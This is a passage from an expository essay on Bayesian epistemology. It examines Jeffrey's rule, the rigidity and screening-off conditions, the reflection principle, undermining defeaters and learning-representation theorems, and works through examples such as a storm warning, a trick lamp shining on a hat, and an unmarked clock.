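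Given this requirement, the bookie is coherent only if he moves from his first credences to his credences in dim light by Jeffrey's rule on the partition of colours. Conversely, following Jeffrey's rule is coherent if his strategy allows every distribution over the colours that gives each colour a credence above zero.

Skyrms prefers the jellybean argument in one respect to the one that uses R. He says the argument with R solves "a slightly different problem" from Jeffrey's, because the person learns R for certain. In the jellybean argument, the person is still uncertain after the dim look, but the argument has to add a later moment when the uncertainty ends.

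### A storm warning

Screening off often fails because whatever raised the credence also affects A by some other route.

**Storm warning example.** The weather service sometimes issues a storm warning for Saturday. A warning makes the woman more confident of rain. It also leads the organisers to cancel matches even if it doesn't rain, because their insurer is strict about warnings.

Her Friday credence in rain is still 0.5, her breakfast credence is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and reflection holds. But her credence in cancellation now depends on her breakfast credence as well as on the weather. Given rain, it is 0.86 if her breakfast credence is 0.9 and 0.26 if it is 0.1. Given no rain, the corresponding values are 0.64 and 0.04.

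The table shows how many matches she would expect the organisers to cancel over 1,000 Saturdays like this one.

| Weather | Breakfast credence in rain is 0.9 | Breakfast credence in rain is 0.1 | All Saturdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 387 of 450 | 13 of 50 | 400 of 500 |
| No rain | 32 of 50 | 18 of 450 | 50 of 500 |
| All weather | 419 of 500 | 31 of 500 | 450 of 1,000 |

The right-hand column contains her old conditional credences of 0.8 and 0.1, so her Friday credences about the weather and the match are the same as when screening off held. She can't tell from those credences alone that screening off has failed, and has to ask how the match depends on R.

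If her breakfast credence is 0.9, conditioning on R gives 0.838. Jeffrey's rule on the partition of rain and no rain still gives 0.73, which is 0.108 too low. Rainy and dry Saturdays each account for half of this error. The rule uses 0.8 instead of 0.86 for rainy Saturdays and 0.1 instead of 0.64 for dry ones. Dry Saturdays are unlikely once her credence in rain is 0.9, but the rule is badly wrong about them, because a dry Saturday on which she expected rain usually has a warning.

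If her breakfast credence is 0.1, conditioning gives 0.062 and Jeffrey's rule gives 0.17, which is 0.108 too high. The two errors average out, so her expected breakfast credence in cancellation is 0.45 under either rule, and Goldstein's averaging condition does not reveal the mistake.

Reflection does reveal it. If she plans to use Jeffrey's rule, she knows on Friday that her breakfast credence in cancellation will be 0.73 if and only if R is true. Her Friday credence in cancellation conditional on R is 0.838, but reflection requires it to be 0.73.

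A friend who knows her plan can make money from this, using tickets that pay $100 if the match is cancelled. On Friday he sells her a ticket for $83.80, with the sale void unless her breakfast credence in rain is 0.9. He also buys a ticket from her for $6.20, with that sale void unless her breakfast credence is 0.1. She considers both prices fair. In the morning he reverses whichever sale stands, at her new price. He either buys back the first ticket for $73 or sells back the second for $17, and he makes $10.80 either way.

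With a good enough record, she could also test screening off by counting. She would compare how often the organisers cancelled on rainy Saturdays after she had been confident with how often they cancelled on rainy Saturdays after she had not, and then do the same for dry Saturdays. In the example, the difference is large in both groups. The test is harder in practice because few Saturdays are both dry and preceded by a confident forecast of rain, and those cases contribute half of the error.

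### Refining the partition

The remedy is to add the missing fact to the partition. Let W be "the weather service has issued a warning". The new partition has four members, one for each combination of rain or no rain with warning or no warning.

If the woman hears the warning clearly, she doesn't need Jeffrey's rule, because she can conditionalise on W. Suppose instead that she hears the local radio through the kitchen wall and can't make out the words. The newsreader's tone makes her 0.9 sure of rain and 0.96 sure of a warning, and she thinks a warning equally likely whether or not it rains. On Friday she expects to hear either this broadcast or a cheerful one, which would lower her credence in rain to 0.1 and convince her that there is no warning. R therefore fixes her credence in all four members.

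| Member of the partition | Friday credence | Breakfast credence | Credence in cancellation given this member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, warning | 0.432 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Rain, no warning | 0.068 | 0.036 | 0.26 |
| No rain, warning | 0.048 | 0.096 | 0.665 |
| No rain, no warning | 0.452 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

The organisers respond only to the weather and the warning, not to what the woman heard through the wall, so the four members of the partition screen off R from cancellation. To apply Jeffrey's rule, she multiplies each breakfast credence by the figure in the last column and adds the results. This gives 0.838, the same as conditioning on R. After a cheerful broadcast, both methods give 0.062.

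She could have used a slightly coarser partition. Her credence doubles in both of the members that include a warning, so the proportion between them stays the same and she can merge them. Her Friday credence in cancellation given a warning is 0.863. With the three members "warning", "rain, no warning" and "no rain, no warning", the rule gives

0.863 × 0.96 + 0.26 × 0.036 + 0.04 × 0.004 = 0.838.

In general, the coarsest workable partition groups together all possibilities whose credences change by the same factor. This helps an agent check an update afterwards, but it doesn't help her choose a partition beforehand, because to calculate the factors she needs her new credence in every possibility, and she wanted Jeffrey's rule to supply those.

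The finest partition, in which each member is a single possibility, is at the other extreme. As Skyrms notes, it always works when there are finitely many possibilities, provided that any possibility with an old credence of zero still has a credence of zero afterwards. But it saves no labour, as Jeffrey complained. Ten yes-or-no questions can give 1,024 possibilities, and twenty can give more than a million.

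So there is no formal procedure for choosing the partition. The woman has to consider what might have changed her credence in rain, and whether any of it bears on the match in some other way. A storm warning does, and a call from a friend on the organising committee might. A gloomy mood probably does not, but if that was what changed her credence, reflection would be in doubt.

She still has to do this work if she uses R itself, because she needs a Friday credence in cancellation given R, and a sensible one has to take warnings into account. Diaconis and Zabell object to this kind of demand because they think it is often forced or unrealistic to expect a person to have prior probabilities for many kinds of sensory experience. A prior for "my credence will be 0.9" is easier to form than a prior for every tone of voice the newsreader might use, but the woman still has to average over those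 tones to get it.

Yablo's proposed rule, active conditioning, would handle the morning of thunderclouds without a finer partition, since a thunderstorm and a drizzle are two ways for it to rain. It would not by itself handle the storm warning, because a warning on a dry day is not a way of raining, and dry days with warnings cause half of the error.

### When the credence has effects of its own

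The organisers in these examples do not know what the woman thinks. Many other things do depend on what she thinks, including her own actions.

Let A be "she takes an umbrella". Suppose she takes one if her breakfast credence in rain is 0.9 and leaves it at home if it is 0.1. On Friday her credence in A is 0.9 given rain and 0.1 given no rain, because those are the probabilities of R in each case. When her credence in rain rises to 0.9, Jeffrey's rule gives A a new credence of

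0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

But she is certain to take the umbrella. Given R, the probability of A is 1 whether or not it rains.

A is a first-order proposition, since it concerns an umbrella, not a credence. So Skyrms's restriction of the condition to first-order propositions does not guarantee that the condition holds. More facts about the weather would not help much either, because they affect the umbrella only through her opinion of them. She needs a partition that includes the umbrella, or something else that distinguishes the two kinds of morning.

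If the organisers rang her at breakfast and cancelled the match whenever she sounded confident of rain, her credence would be one of the causes of the cancellation. The weather would no longer screen off her credence from the cancellation.

### When A is R itself

The failure is clearest when A is R, the proposition that her breakfast credence in rain is 0.9. Screening off would require P(R|Ei and R) = P(R|Ei). The left side is always 1, so the right side must be too. So each member of the partition must settle whether R is true.

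The partition into rain and no rain does not settle this. As the previous section showed, Jeffrey's rule leaves the woman 0.9 sure of rain but only 0.82 sure that her credence in rain is 0.9, while second-order conditionalisation makes her certain that it is 0.9.

A first-order refinement of the partition can bring the figure closer to 1. In the radio example, she hears the worrying tone whenever there is a warning, so R's probability is 1 given either member with a warning. It is 0.018/0.068, or about 0.26, given rain and no warning, and close to zero given neither rain nor a warning. Applying Jeffrey's rule to the four members gives her a credence of about 0.97 in R.

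To reach 1 by this method, she needs first-order facts that reveal her breakfast credence without fail. Whether she takes her umbrella happens to be such a fact, because she always takes it when R is true and never otherwise. Ordinary facts about the weather don't always reveal her credence, since people can look at the same sky and form different opinions.

The match example also conflicts with reflection in the way Park describes. If the woman applies the rule to R on the partition of rain and no rain, her breakfast credence in R will be 0.82 when R is true and 0.18 when it is false. She can work this out on Friday. So, supposing that her breakfast credence in R will be 0.82, she should be certain of R, but under reflection her credence should be 0.82.

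The argument applies reflection to R, which is a proposition about a credence, and one might doubt that the principle extends that far. Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* describes reflection as a constraint on how credences about one's own credences relate to credences about "non-credal matters". Read strictly, this description covers rain and cancellation but not R.

This restriction would not help the woman much. Suppose a friend will settle a bet on R by asking her at breakfast what odds she would accept on rain. If she follows Jeffrey's rule, she will sell him a $100 ticket on R for $82 on a morning when R is true. He is sure to win $18, and she could have avoided the loss by noticing what she thinks.

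The Moorean absurdity that Park warns of is harder to see here, since being 0.82 sure of one's own credence may sound more modest than absurd. But a worse case is easy to construct.

**Example (the closed curtains).** On Friday the woman expects to oversleep and leave the curtains closed. Her credence in rain is 0.5, and she gives probability 0.8 to it still being 0.5 when she has breakfast, 0.1 to it being 0.9, and 0.1 to it being 0.1. Reflection holds.

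In fact she wakes up early, opens the curtains and becomes 0.9 sure of rain. Whether she would open them had nothing to do with the weather, so "my credence in rain is 0.5" has a probability of 0.8 both given rain and given no rain. Jeffrey's rule therefore leaves that probability at 0.8, and it gives R a new credence of only 0.164.

She is now 90% sure that it will rain and 80% sure that she regards rain as a toss-up. Saying this aloud would sound much like "it's raining, but I don't believe it". Second-order conditionalisation avoids this absurdity because it makes her certain of R and reduces her credence in the other two possibilities to zero.

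The obvious defence of Jeffrey's rule, given in the previous section, is to use a partition that combines the weather with the woman's breakfast credence. In this example, the partition has six members. She gives 0.9 to "rain, and my credence is 0.9", 0.1 to "no rain, and my credence is 0.9", and zero to the other four. Jeffrey's rule then agrees with second-order conditionalisation about R as well as about rain.

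Third-level propositions, such as "I am certain that R is true", do not lead to a regress if she is already sure on Friday that she will know her own breakfast credences. That proposition is then true whenever R is, so the six members settle it too. If she thinks she may misjudge her own credences, R does not settle the third-level proposition, and she needs to divide the partition again.

The defence works, but it removes some of the appeal of Jeffrey's rule. Jeffrey designed the rule for a person who cannot name anything she has become certain of, but the larger partition helps only because the woman has become certain of R. She also needs Friday credences about what her breakfast credence would be, which she would not need with a partition of rain and no rain. She can usually keep the simpler partition for the match, as long as it screens off R from cancellation.

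Park's case against Jeffrey's rule applies only to higher-order credences. *Higher Order Conditionalization and Undermining* (2015) extends second-order conditionalisation to evidence that undermines an earlier credence. But in *Jeffrey Conditionalization and Value Changes*, Park defends Jeffrey's rule for what he calls "Jeffrey partial learning". He takes Dmitri Gallow's argument, which derives conditionalisation from the aim of having accurate credences, and extends it to people who learn something only in part. He concludes that they should follow Jeffrey's rule, or at least that their update should be rigid.

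## What if one later learns that the credence was badly formed?

A rigid update can cause trouble when a person later learns that something was wrong with how she reached her new credence. Suppose a shopper glances at a hat that looks red and becomes confident that it is red. Then she notices a trick lamp that can make a hat look any colour, whatever its real colour. She should go back to the credence she had before she saw the hat.

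The lamp removes her reason for thinking that the hat is red, but it is not evidence that the hat is green or blue. Philosophers call such a fact an undermining (or undercutting) defeater. A rebutting defeater, such as a receipt for a green hat, is evidence against the belief itself.

Gallow (2014), in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, supposes that a die roll settles the lighting and a coin flip settles the colour, so the lamp is irrelevant to the colour before she looks. It has to become relevant once she has looked.

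David Christensen raised a broader worry in 1992. He accepted confirmational holism, the view that what an experience supports depends on a person's background beliefs. According to Konek's *The Art of Learning*, Christensen objected that Jeffrey's rule takes the first effect of an experience as given and so doesn't explain how that effect depends on what the person already believed. Weisberg goes further in *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009), arguing that a rigid update cannot make the lamp relevant at all.

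### Why a rigid update preserves independence

Let E be "the hat is red" and D be "the light is deceptive". Before the glance they are independent, so P(D|E) and P(D|not-E) both equal P(D). Suppose that the glance changes her credence in E and that the update is rigid on the partition {E, not-E}. Then:

1. P'(D|E) = P(D|E) = P(D), by rigidity and then by independence.
2. P'(D|not-E) = P(D|not-E) = P(D), for the same reasons.
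3. P'(D) = P(D) × P'(E) + P(D) × P'(not-E) = P(D).

Lines 1 and 3 give P'(D|E) = P'(D), so D and E are still independent. Independence is symmetric, so P'(E|D) = P'(E). If she now learns that the light is deceptive, her credence in red does not change. Miller (2019), in *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning*, proves the same result for partitions of any size.

The result covers only whether a proposition is independent of the members of the partition. A rigid update can still make two other propositions dependent on each other, and most of the replies to Weisberg use this fact.

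### The red hat

Before looking, the shopper has a credence of 0.5 that the hat is red and 0.1 that the light is deceptive. In good light, a hat looks red with probability 0.95 if it is red and 0.05 if it is not. In deceptive light, it looks red with probability 0.5 either way. Let L be "the hat looks red".

The probability of L is 0.4275 + 0.025 + 0.0225 + 0.025 = 0.5. The first two terms are the red-hat cases and sum to 0.4525, so P(E|L) = 0.4525/0.5 = 0.905. The table compares conditioning on L with using Jeffrey's rule on {E, not-E} to reach the same credence in red.

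| Possibility | Before looking | Conditioning on L | Jeffrey's rule on {E, not-E} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, good light | 0.45 | 0.855 | 0.8145 |
| Red, deceptive light | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0905 |
| Not red, good light | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.0855 |
| Not red, deceptive light | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0095 |
| Credence in red | 0.5 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Credence in red, given deceptive light | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.905 |

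If she conditioned on L, learning about the lamp returns her to 0.5. If she used Jeffrey's rule, she stays at 0.905.

The screening-off condition has failed, because even if she knew the hat's colour, its look would still bear on the lighting. Given that the hat is red, the probability of deceptive light is 0.1. Given that it is red and also looks red, the probability falls to 0.025/0.4525, or about 0.055, because a red hat is less likely to look red under the lamp. Given that it looks red but is not, the probability is 0.025/0.0475, or about 0.53. The two changes cancel out and leave her overall credence in deceptive light at 0.1, so she can't detect the mistake by checking that credence alone.

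Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, objects that Weisberg applies Jeffrey's rule to a partition on which rigidity clearly fails. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* also finds the choice of partition unjustified. The proof does not refute Jeffrey's rule, as both papers say, since Jeffrey never recommended it where rigidity fails. But the proof shows that the obvious partition is the wrong one in a very ordinary case. Konek thinks this case is typical. He doubts that rigidity ever holds, because almost any experience that changes a credence also creates new underminers, which can be any facts that make the process unreliable.

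The failure often does no harm, though. Suppose the shopper's credence that the hat is her sister's is 0.8 if it is red and 0.2 if it is not, whatever the light. Both methods then give an overall credence of 0.8 × 0.905 + 0.2 × 0.095 = 0.743. Jeffrey's rule gives the wrong credence only when she learns about the lamp, because her credence should then fall to 0.5 and the rule leaves it at 0.743.

### The order of discovery

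Weisberg also argues that the observer's final opinion of the hat should not depend on whether she notices the lamp before or after she looks at the hat. If she notices the lamp first, the look should leave her credence at 0.5. But if she looks first and uses Jeffrey's rule on {E, not-E}, her credence ends at 0.905.

Hartry Field's 1978 account of how an experience sets the new credence in red does not avoid this problem. He proposed that each experience should multiply a person's odds by a fixed factor, which makes the order of updates irrelevant. But then the experience has the same effect on her odds whatever she knows about the light. Weisberg uses a theorem Carl Wagner published in 2002 to argue that no other account can do better. Under mild conditions, if two Jeffrey updates lead to the same credences in either order, each must change the odds by the same factor in both orders. In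 Weisberg's example, a glance at a jellybean raises a credence in red from 0.1 to 0.9, which multiplies the odds by 81. For the order not to matter, the glance must also multiply the odds by 81 for somebody who already knows that the light is tinted red.

This dilemma also depends on the coarse partition. If the shopper's partition has the four members in the table, the look multiplies her credences by 1.9, 1, 0.1 and 1, in the order of the rows, and they are then rescaled to sum to 1. These factors are the same whether or not she has seen the lamp. Both factors for deceptive light are 1, so if she already knows about the lamp, she learns nothing about the colour from the look. It makes no difference whether she looks or learns about the lamp first, and her background beliefs still affect the result.

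Weisberg anticipates the reply that one could use a finer partition. But the finest partition fits any new credences, so if the choice of partition were free, the inputs alone would determine the result. Jeffrey was content to leave the choice of partition to trained perception, outside the theory of rationality. Weisberg disagrees, because someone who became more confident in Marxism in response to smelling strawberries would surely be making a mistake.

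### What the glance changed

Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, thinks that Weisberg misdescribed the inputs. In Huber's version, Sophia looks at a sock and becomes more confident that it is red. He argues that if the only direct effect was on her credence in red, she has formed no new view about how she became more confident. For all she believes, the cause may have been vision, testimony, clairvoyance or a lapse of rationality. She therefore has no reason to lower her credence when she hears about the light.

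He is right about the unusual case of a person who wakes up with a credence of 0.905 that a hat is red and has no idea why. That person learns little from hearing about a lamp in the shop. But the shopper knows that she looked at the hat, and the glance changed her credences about the light conditional on the hat's colour.

Huber says that a fact can undermine her new credence only if it was already relevant to the colour before she looked or is part of the partition itself. At one point he treats her unchanged credence about the light as a rough sign that she does not regard the light as an underminer. The sign is only rough because, in the hat example, looking leaves her credence in deceptive light at 0.1, yet the lamp completely undermines the look. Huber allows for such cases in a footnote, noting that several effects on a credence may cancel out.

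They do not cancel in his own example, where the light makes every sock look red. If the shopper's lamp made every hat look red, the probability of L would be 0.55, and learning L would raise her credence in the lamp from 0.1 to 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18.

Huber's second option is for the shopper to use the four members in the table as her partition, much as the storm warning required a finer partition. Miller, following Jeffrey, recommends the same remedy. If the shopper gives the four members credences of 0.855, 0.05, 0.045 and 0.05, Jeffrey's rule keeps those credences, and her credence returns to 0.5 when she learns about the lamp.

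So Jeffrey's rule is consistent with undermining. But the four numbers she puts in already contain the new dependence between colour and light, and the rule does not help her find them. Miller accepts this limitation. Huber concludes that the paradox may limit where the rule applies but does not make it invalid. He says the same of ranking theory and Dempster-Shafer theory, two other formal accounts of belief to which Weisberg later extended his argument in *Updating, Undermining, and Independence* (2015).

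### Evidence that depends on a theory

Gallow tries to supply the missing numbers. On his account, the glance does not simply give the shopper the evidence that the hat is red. It gives her that evidence if the light is good, and no evidence about the colour if the light is deceptive. Write t1, t2 and so on for her background theories, which form a partition, and ei for the evidence she has if ti is true. His first rule is

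P'(A) = sum of P(A|ti and ei) × P(ti), over all the theories.

For the hat, this gives 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. When she learns that the light is deceptive, her credence in red goes back to 0.5, as it should.

However, the 0.95 is too high, because Gallow's rule makes her certain that the hat is red once she supposes that the light is good, and hats sometimes look the wrong colour even in good light. Miller raises this objection with Jeffrey's example of a cloth seen by candlelight. A person may know all about the lighting and her own eyesight and still be unsure of the cloth's colour because its appearance was unclear.

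Gallow could divide good light into two theories, "the light is good and the look is right" and "the light is good and the look is wrong", with prior probabilities of 0.855 and 0.045. Her evidence is that the hat is red on the first theory and that it is not red on the second. The rule then gives 0.855 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.905, the correct answer. But "the look is right" is a claim about this particular glance, so it is hardly a background theory, and she needs a prior probability for it.

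His first rule also never changes her credence in a background theory. This is harmless with the trick lamp, but if the lamp makes every hat look red, the fact that the hat looks red should make her more confident that the lamp is on. Gallow therefore adds a second rule, which multiplies each P(ti) by a factor for how well that theory predicted the evidence. The rule compares the theories only on evidence that is accepted on all of them, in this case that the hat looks red. With the formula as Miller gives it, her credence in the red lamp rises from 0.1 to about 0.14, compared with 0.18 if she conditions on L. The increase is smaller because the formula averages in a neutral score for the disputed claim that the hat is red.

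Huber and Miller each show that Gallow's rules are special cases of Jeffrey's rule, applied to a partition whose members combine a theory with its evidence. Gallow's rules are therefore also rigid. They avoid Weisberg's argument because the partition already includes the underminers, so Gallow's contribution is advice about the inputs to Jeffrey's rule.

Some of Miller's other objections are weaker. In one, a person starts with a credence of 0.2 that a hat is red and thinks normal light and red light are equally likely. Followers of G. E. Moore, who held that we can trust our senses without first ruling out sceptical possibilities, would let her raise her credence to 0.9 after seeing that the hat looks red. Gallow's second rule cannot raise it above 0.6. But this limit seems reasonable, because looking red is poor evidence that the hat is red when red light is as likely as normal light.

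Miller also points out that several underminers can be true together. For example, the lamp may be on and the shopper may have taken a drug that distorts colours. Since background theories must exclude one another, n independent underminers require at least 2^n theories. Miller concedes that Jeffrey's rule needs very fine partitions for the same reason.

### Estimating the chance of the experience

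Under Konek's rule, a person who has had an experience instead estimates how likely she was to have it in each possibility she distinguishes. She then multiplies her old credence in each possibility by the estimate for that possibility and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. She needs no earlier opinion about the experience and may never have imagined it. She doesn't have to do this calculation consciously, as long as she updates as if she had.

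Suppose the shopper's estimates for a red hat are 0.95 in good light and 0.5 in deceptive light, and her estimates for a hat of another colour are 0.05 in good light and 0.5 in deceptive light. The rule gives 0.905, then 0.5 when she learns about the lamp.

In Konek's example, a man is reading on a train when his left arm begins to tingle. His credence that he is about to have a heart attack jumps from 0.001 to 0.99. He has a credence of 0.5 that he has been leaning on his elbow, which might have pinched a nerve. He estimates the chance of such an experience as 0.99 if he is going to have a heart attack, 0.1 if he is not but has been leaning on his elbow, and 0.01 if neither is true.

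Konek's rule gives him a credence of only about 0.018 in a heart attack, because heart attacks are so rare. If a stranger then tells him that he has been leaning on his elbow, it falls to about 0.0098. If he finds that he has not been leaning, it rises to about 0.09. Leaning became relevant to whether he is having a heart attack only after the tingling. The rule also corrects his panicked credence of 0.99, which Jeffrey's rule would have accepted.

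Konek shows that his rule agrees with Jeffrey's under two conditions. The chance of the experience must be the same in every possibility within a member of the partition, and it must vary between members in proportion to how the experience changed the credence in each. The shopper's coarse partition fails the first condition, because a red hat looks red with probability 0.95 in good light and 0.5 in deceptive light.

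Konek defends the rule on grounds of accuracy. For anyone who breaks it, some sequence of credences that follows it has higher expected accuracy, whatever the objective chances are. The rule also avoids Daniel Garber's 1980 objection to Field. The glance at the hat multiplies the shopper's odds on red by about 9.5. If a second, identical glance multiplied them by 9.5 again, her credence in red would reach 0.989, though she had learned nothing new. On Konek's account, after the first experience a second is almost certain to be the same whatever the hat's colour, so it leaves her credence unchanged.

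Konek only partly answers Christensen's worry. A person's estimates reflect what she believes about lamps, nerves and so on, which explains how her background beliefs affect an update. But Konek says little about which estimates she should make and, like Jeffrey, leaves this to skill in the particular field.

### Does the appearance need its own partition?

The simplest remedy in the hat example was to condition on L. Colour and light can then become dependent, because she conditions on neither. Weisberg and Gallow reply that L can be undermined too, and Gallow says that retreating to appearances "just moves the bump in the carpet". In Weisberg's example, she gets what seems to be a call from a neurology lab, saying that she is a poor judge of her own colour experiences. In Gallow's, a rogue neuroscientist has slipped her a drug that makes her a poor judge of them.

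Suppose the probability that she took the drug is 0.01, independent of the colour, the light and L. Without the drug she always judges correctly how the hat looks to her, and with it she is right only half the time. Let J be "I judge that the hat looks red". If she conditions on J, her credence in L is 0.995 and her credence in red is about 0.901, so the possibility that she took the drug makes almost no difference. If she later learns that she did take it, her credence in red should fall to 0.5. But if she had conditioned on L, she would be certain of L, and her credence in red would stay at 0.905 after she learned about the drug.

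Adding the appearance to the algebra therefore solves the problem for the lamp, but the same problem arises for the drug. Adding J solves it for the drug, but she might be wrong about J. The regress ends only if she reaches a proposition that nothing could undermine. Weisberg and Gallow claim that anyone who thinks every belief based on experience can be undermined cannot also hold that people always learn by these rules. They do not insist that every proposition can be undermined. On Konek's account, the only thing beyond doubt is that she had "that" experience, whatever it was like. She can be unsure whether the hat looked red and lower her credence in L when the lab rings.

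A person can accept the regress and still stop early. Each further underminer in the example is less likely than the one before, and the shopper loses only about 0.004 by leaving the drug out, unless she has reason to think she took it. If the lab calls, she can go back to the credences she had before the glance and redo the update with the drug included.

Her own credence can also serve as evidence, in place of the appearance. Let R be "after looking, my credence in red is 0.905". Suppose she expects to have this credence if the hat looks red and 0.095 if it does not, and expects no news about the lamp before then. R is then true exactly when L is. Conditioning on R gives 0.905, in agreement with reflection, and conditioning on the deceptive light as well returns her credence to 0.5. Her confidence was evidence of a red hat only while she did not know about the lamp.

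R differs from L when she sees the lamp first. The hat may still look red, but her credence in red stays at 0.5, so R is false. Weisberg argues that a person who learns different propositions in different orders will end up disagreeing with herself about one of them. She should disagree with herself about R, because she had a credence of 0.905 in one case and not in the other. Her credence that the hat is red ends at 0.5 in both. But R has its own equivalent of the drug, since she may misjudge how confident she was.

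## When is one's own new credence a poor guide?

The shopper discovered the lamp only after looking at the hat. Sometimes, though, a person can see in advance that her later credence will be a poor guide, even though she knows exactly what it will be. She then has good reason to violate reflection.

### Later credences one should not follow

**Forgetting.** On Saturday afternoon the woman is standing in the rain, certain that it is raining. She also knows that in a year she will have forgotten this Saturday. Her credence that it rained will then be 0.5, because about half of the Saturdays in her town are wet. Reflection would require her to lower her credence to 0.5 now.

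On Friday she learns that somebody will put a drug in her breakfast coffee that makes anyone who drinks it 0.9 confident of rain, whatever the sky looks like. She is now certain of R, the proposition that her breakfast credence in rain will be 0.9, but her Friday credence in rain should stay at 0.5.

In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow describes ways people could manipulate their own future beliefs. Somebody could print the case for a claim in a clean, bold font on good paper and the case against it in Comic Sans. Or she could ask a friend to tell her in a year that she is popular, knowing that by then she will have forgotten asking.

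Manipulation of this kind works only if the later self doesn't know about it or can't correct for it. Suppose an umbrella seller shows the woman photographs of dark clouds. If she remembers that he shows them whatever the weather, she can ignore them, and reflection still holds.

Conditioning on R does no harm in the drug case, because it leaves her credence in rain at 0.5, as it did when her morning opinions followed her mood. Cases like these are the reason for limiting reflection to credences that come from learning. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, takes the original principle to be about learning or other favourable changes, and adds a similar backward-looking principle. Such a principle makes sense for someone who has forgotten something, since her earlier self knew more than she does.

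### Which changes could come from learning?

This restriction needs a test for learning that works even when a person cannot say what she learned. The statisticians Diaconis and Zabell supplied one in 1982, and *Superconditioning* takes its title from the name for their result. Let P be a person's old credences and P' her new ones. The change from P to P' can be represented as conditioning on some proposition, possibly one for which she has no words, if and only if there is a number B such that

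P'(w) ≤ B × P(w)

for every possibility w. The representation divides each of her possibilities into finer ones and conditions on a proposition about those.

For example, the woman's credence in rain goes from 0.5 to 0.9. Hearing a siren that sounds before every rainy day and before one dry day in nine would cause the same change, since 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5/9) = 0.9. The siren need not exist, because the theorem shows only that the change has the same form as one that such a siren could cause.

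With finitely many possibilities, the condition only forbids raising a credence from zero. Forgetting that Saturday was wet violates it, because the credence that Saturday was dry goes from 0 to 0.5. But the drug satisfies it, because it raises her credence from 0.5 to 0.9, just as the siren would.

Huttegger gets a stronger test by considering every set of credences that the person might end up with. Call her prior P and her possible posteriors P1, P2 and so on. He proves that one can represent the shift as conditioning on the members of some partition if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors:

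P(w) = sum of Bi × Pi(w), for every possibility w,

where the weights Bi are not negative and sum to 1.

If she will condition on whichever member of a partition is true, the laws of probability imply that her prior is the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the members. For the converse, Huttegger pairs each possibility w with each label i, using one label for each posterior Pi, and gives the pair the probability Bi × Pi(w), where Bi is the weight of Pi in the average. Conditioning on label i then yields Pi, and summing over the labels returns the prior.

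The woman had a prior of 0.5 in rain and was certain that her credence at breakfast would be either 0.6 or 0.9, which violated Goldstein's averaging condition. The theorem implies that no learning could produce such a shift, even learning she could never express. A prior of 0.8 would satisfy the condition if she gave a weight of two-thirds to 0.9 and one-third to 0.6.

Her prior in each proposition must be a weighted average of her possible posteriors, with the same weights for every proposition. Suppose her prior is 0.5 in rain and 0.45 in cancellation. On some mornings she will have credence 0.9 in both, and on all others 0.1 in rain and 0.2 in cancellation. Each prior lies between its two posteriors. But the prior in rain requires equal weights, which would make her prior in cancellation 0.55 rather than 0.45. Something other than learning must therefore account for part of the change.

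This bears on a disagreement between Jeffrey and David Lewis. Lewis thought that an ideal agent always conditionalises and that Jeffrey's rule is for limited people who may mistake their evidence. Huttegger replies that if the possible results of a Jeffrey update satisfy the averaging condition, the limited person has an ideal counterpart who reaches the same credences by conditionalising. He also mentions Skyrms's model of an automaton that conditionalises in a machine language its engineer can't read, so the engineer sees its probabilities shift for no stated reason. The theorem gives the condition under which such shifts can come from conditionalising.

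On a view that Timothy Williamson introduced and Sarah Moss developed, a person's credences at any time should equal an underlying prior conditional on the evidence she has at that time, whatever her past credences were. The woman who forgets is therefore rational both in the rain and a year later. Huttegger shows that her credences at the two times are still constrained, because some prior must be an average of her possible credences at the first time and also of those at the second. In the forgetting case, a prior of 0.5 meets this condition. But if her credence in rain might be 0.6 or 0.9 at the first time and 0.2 or 0.4 at the second, no prior fits both. She would be sure to favour an even-money bet on rain at the first time and one against rain at the second.

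### Bad credences that pass the test

Passing the averaging test is necessary for learning but not sufficient. The woman whose morning opinions follow her mood passes it but learns nothing about the weather.

Huttegger discusses a worse case, adapted from Dorst and others. There are two possible posteriors, P1 and P2, and each gives probability 9/10 to the person having the other. He calls them "anti-experts". A prior halfway between them passes the test.

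**Example (the reversed barometer).** Suppose the woman's breakfast credence in rain will be 0.1 if it is going to rain and 0.9 if it is not, and she knows this. When she is 0.9 confident of rain, she must also be 0.9 confident that her credence in rain is 0.1. On Friday her credence in rain is 0.5, and R is conclusive evidence that it will stay dry.

The test misses the problem because nothing connects the labels to her actual credences. In the labelled model, conditioning on the label for a credence of 0.9 gives rain a probability of 0.9, but she actually has that credence only on dry days. Huttegger therefore warns that the conditioning propositions may be mere mathematical artefacts.

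If she noticed that her credence in rain was 0.9, she would conclude that it was going to stay dry, so she could not remain in this state. The example works only because she doesn't know her own credences, as a further result shows. Let Ai be the proposition that her posterior is Pi. If each Pi assigns probability 1 to Ai, then P(B and Ai) = Bi × Pi(B) for any proposition B, and P(Ai) = Bi. Dividing the first equation by the second gives P(B|Ai) = Pi(B), which is reflection. So the averaging condition gives reflection when a person is sure to know her own credences, but not in general.

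### The unmarked clock

Someone who cannot tell exactly what her own credences are need not be as badly off as an anti-expert. The standard example is an unmarked clock whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. Williamson used it to question the principle that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it. David Christensen and Adam Elga each used it to argue against reflection.

In a simple version, a viewer across the room can read the hand only to within a minute. Before looking, she thinks all 60 positions equally likely. If the hand is at 17 past, her evidence is that it is at 16, 17 or 18 past, and she should give each a credence of 1/3. If it is at 18 past, her evidence is that it is at 17, 18 or 19 past, and so on around the clock.

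Let H be "it is 16, 17 or 18 past", and suppose the hand is at 17. Her evidence entails H, so her credence in H should be 1. But she thinks it two-thirds likely that the hand is at 16 or 18, and in either of those positions her evidence would support a credence of only 2/3 in H. The average of the credences that she thinks her evidence might support is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 7/9, or about 0.78.

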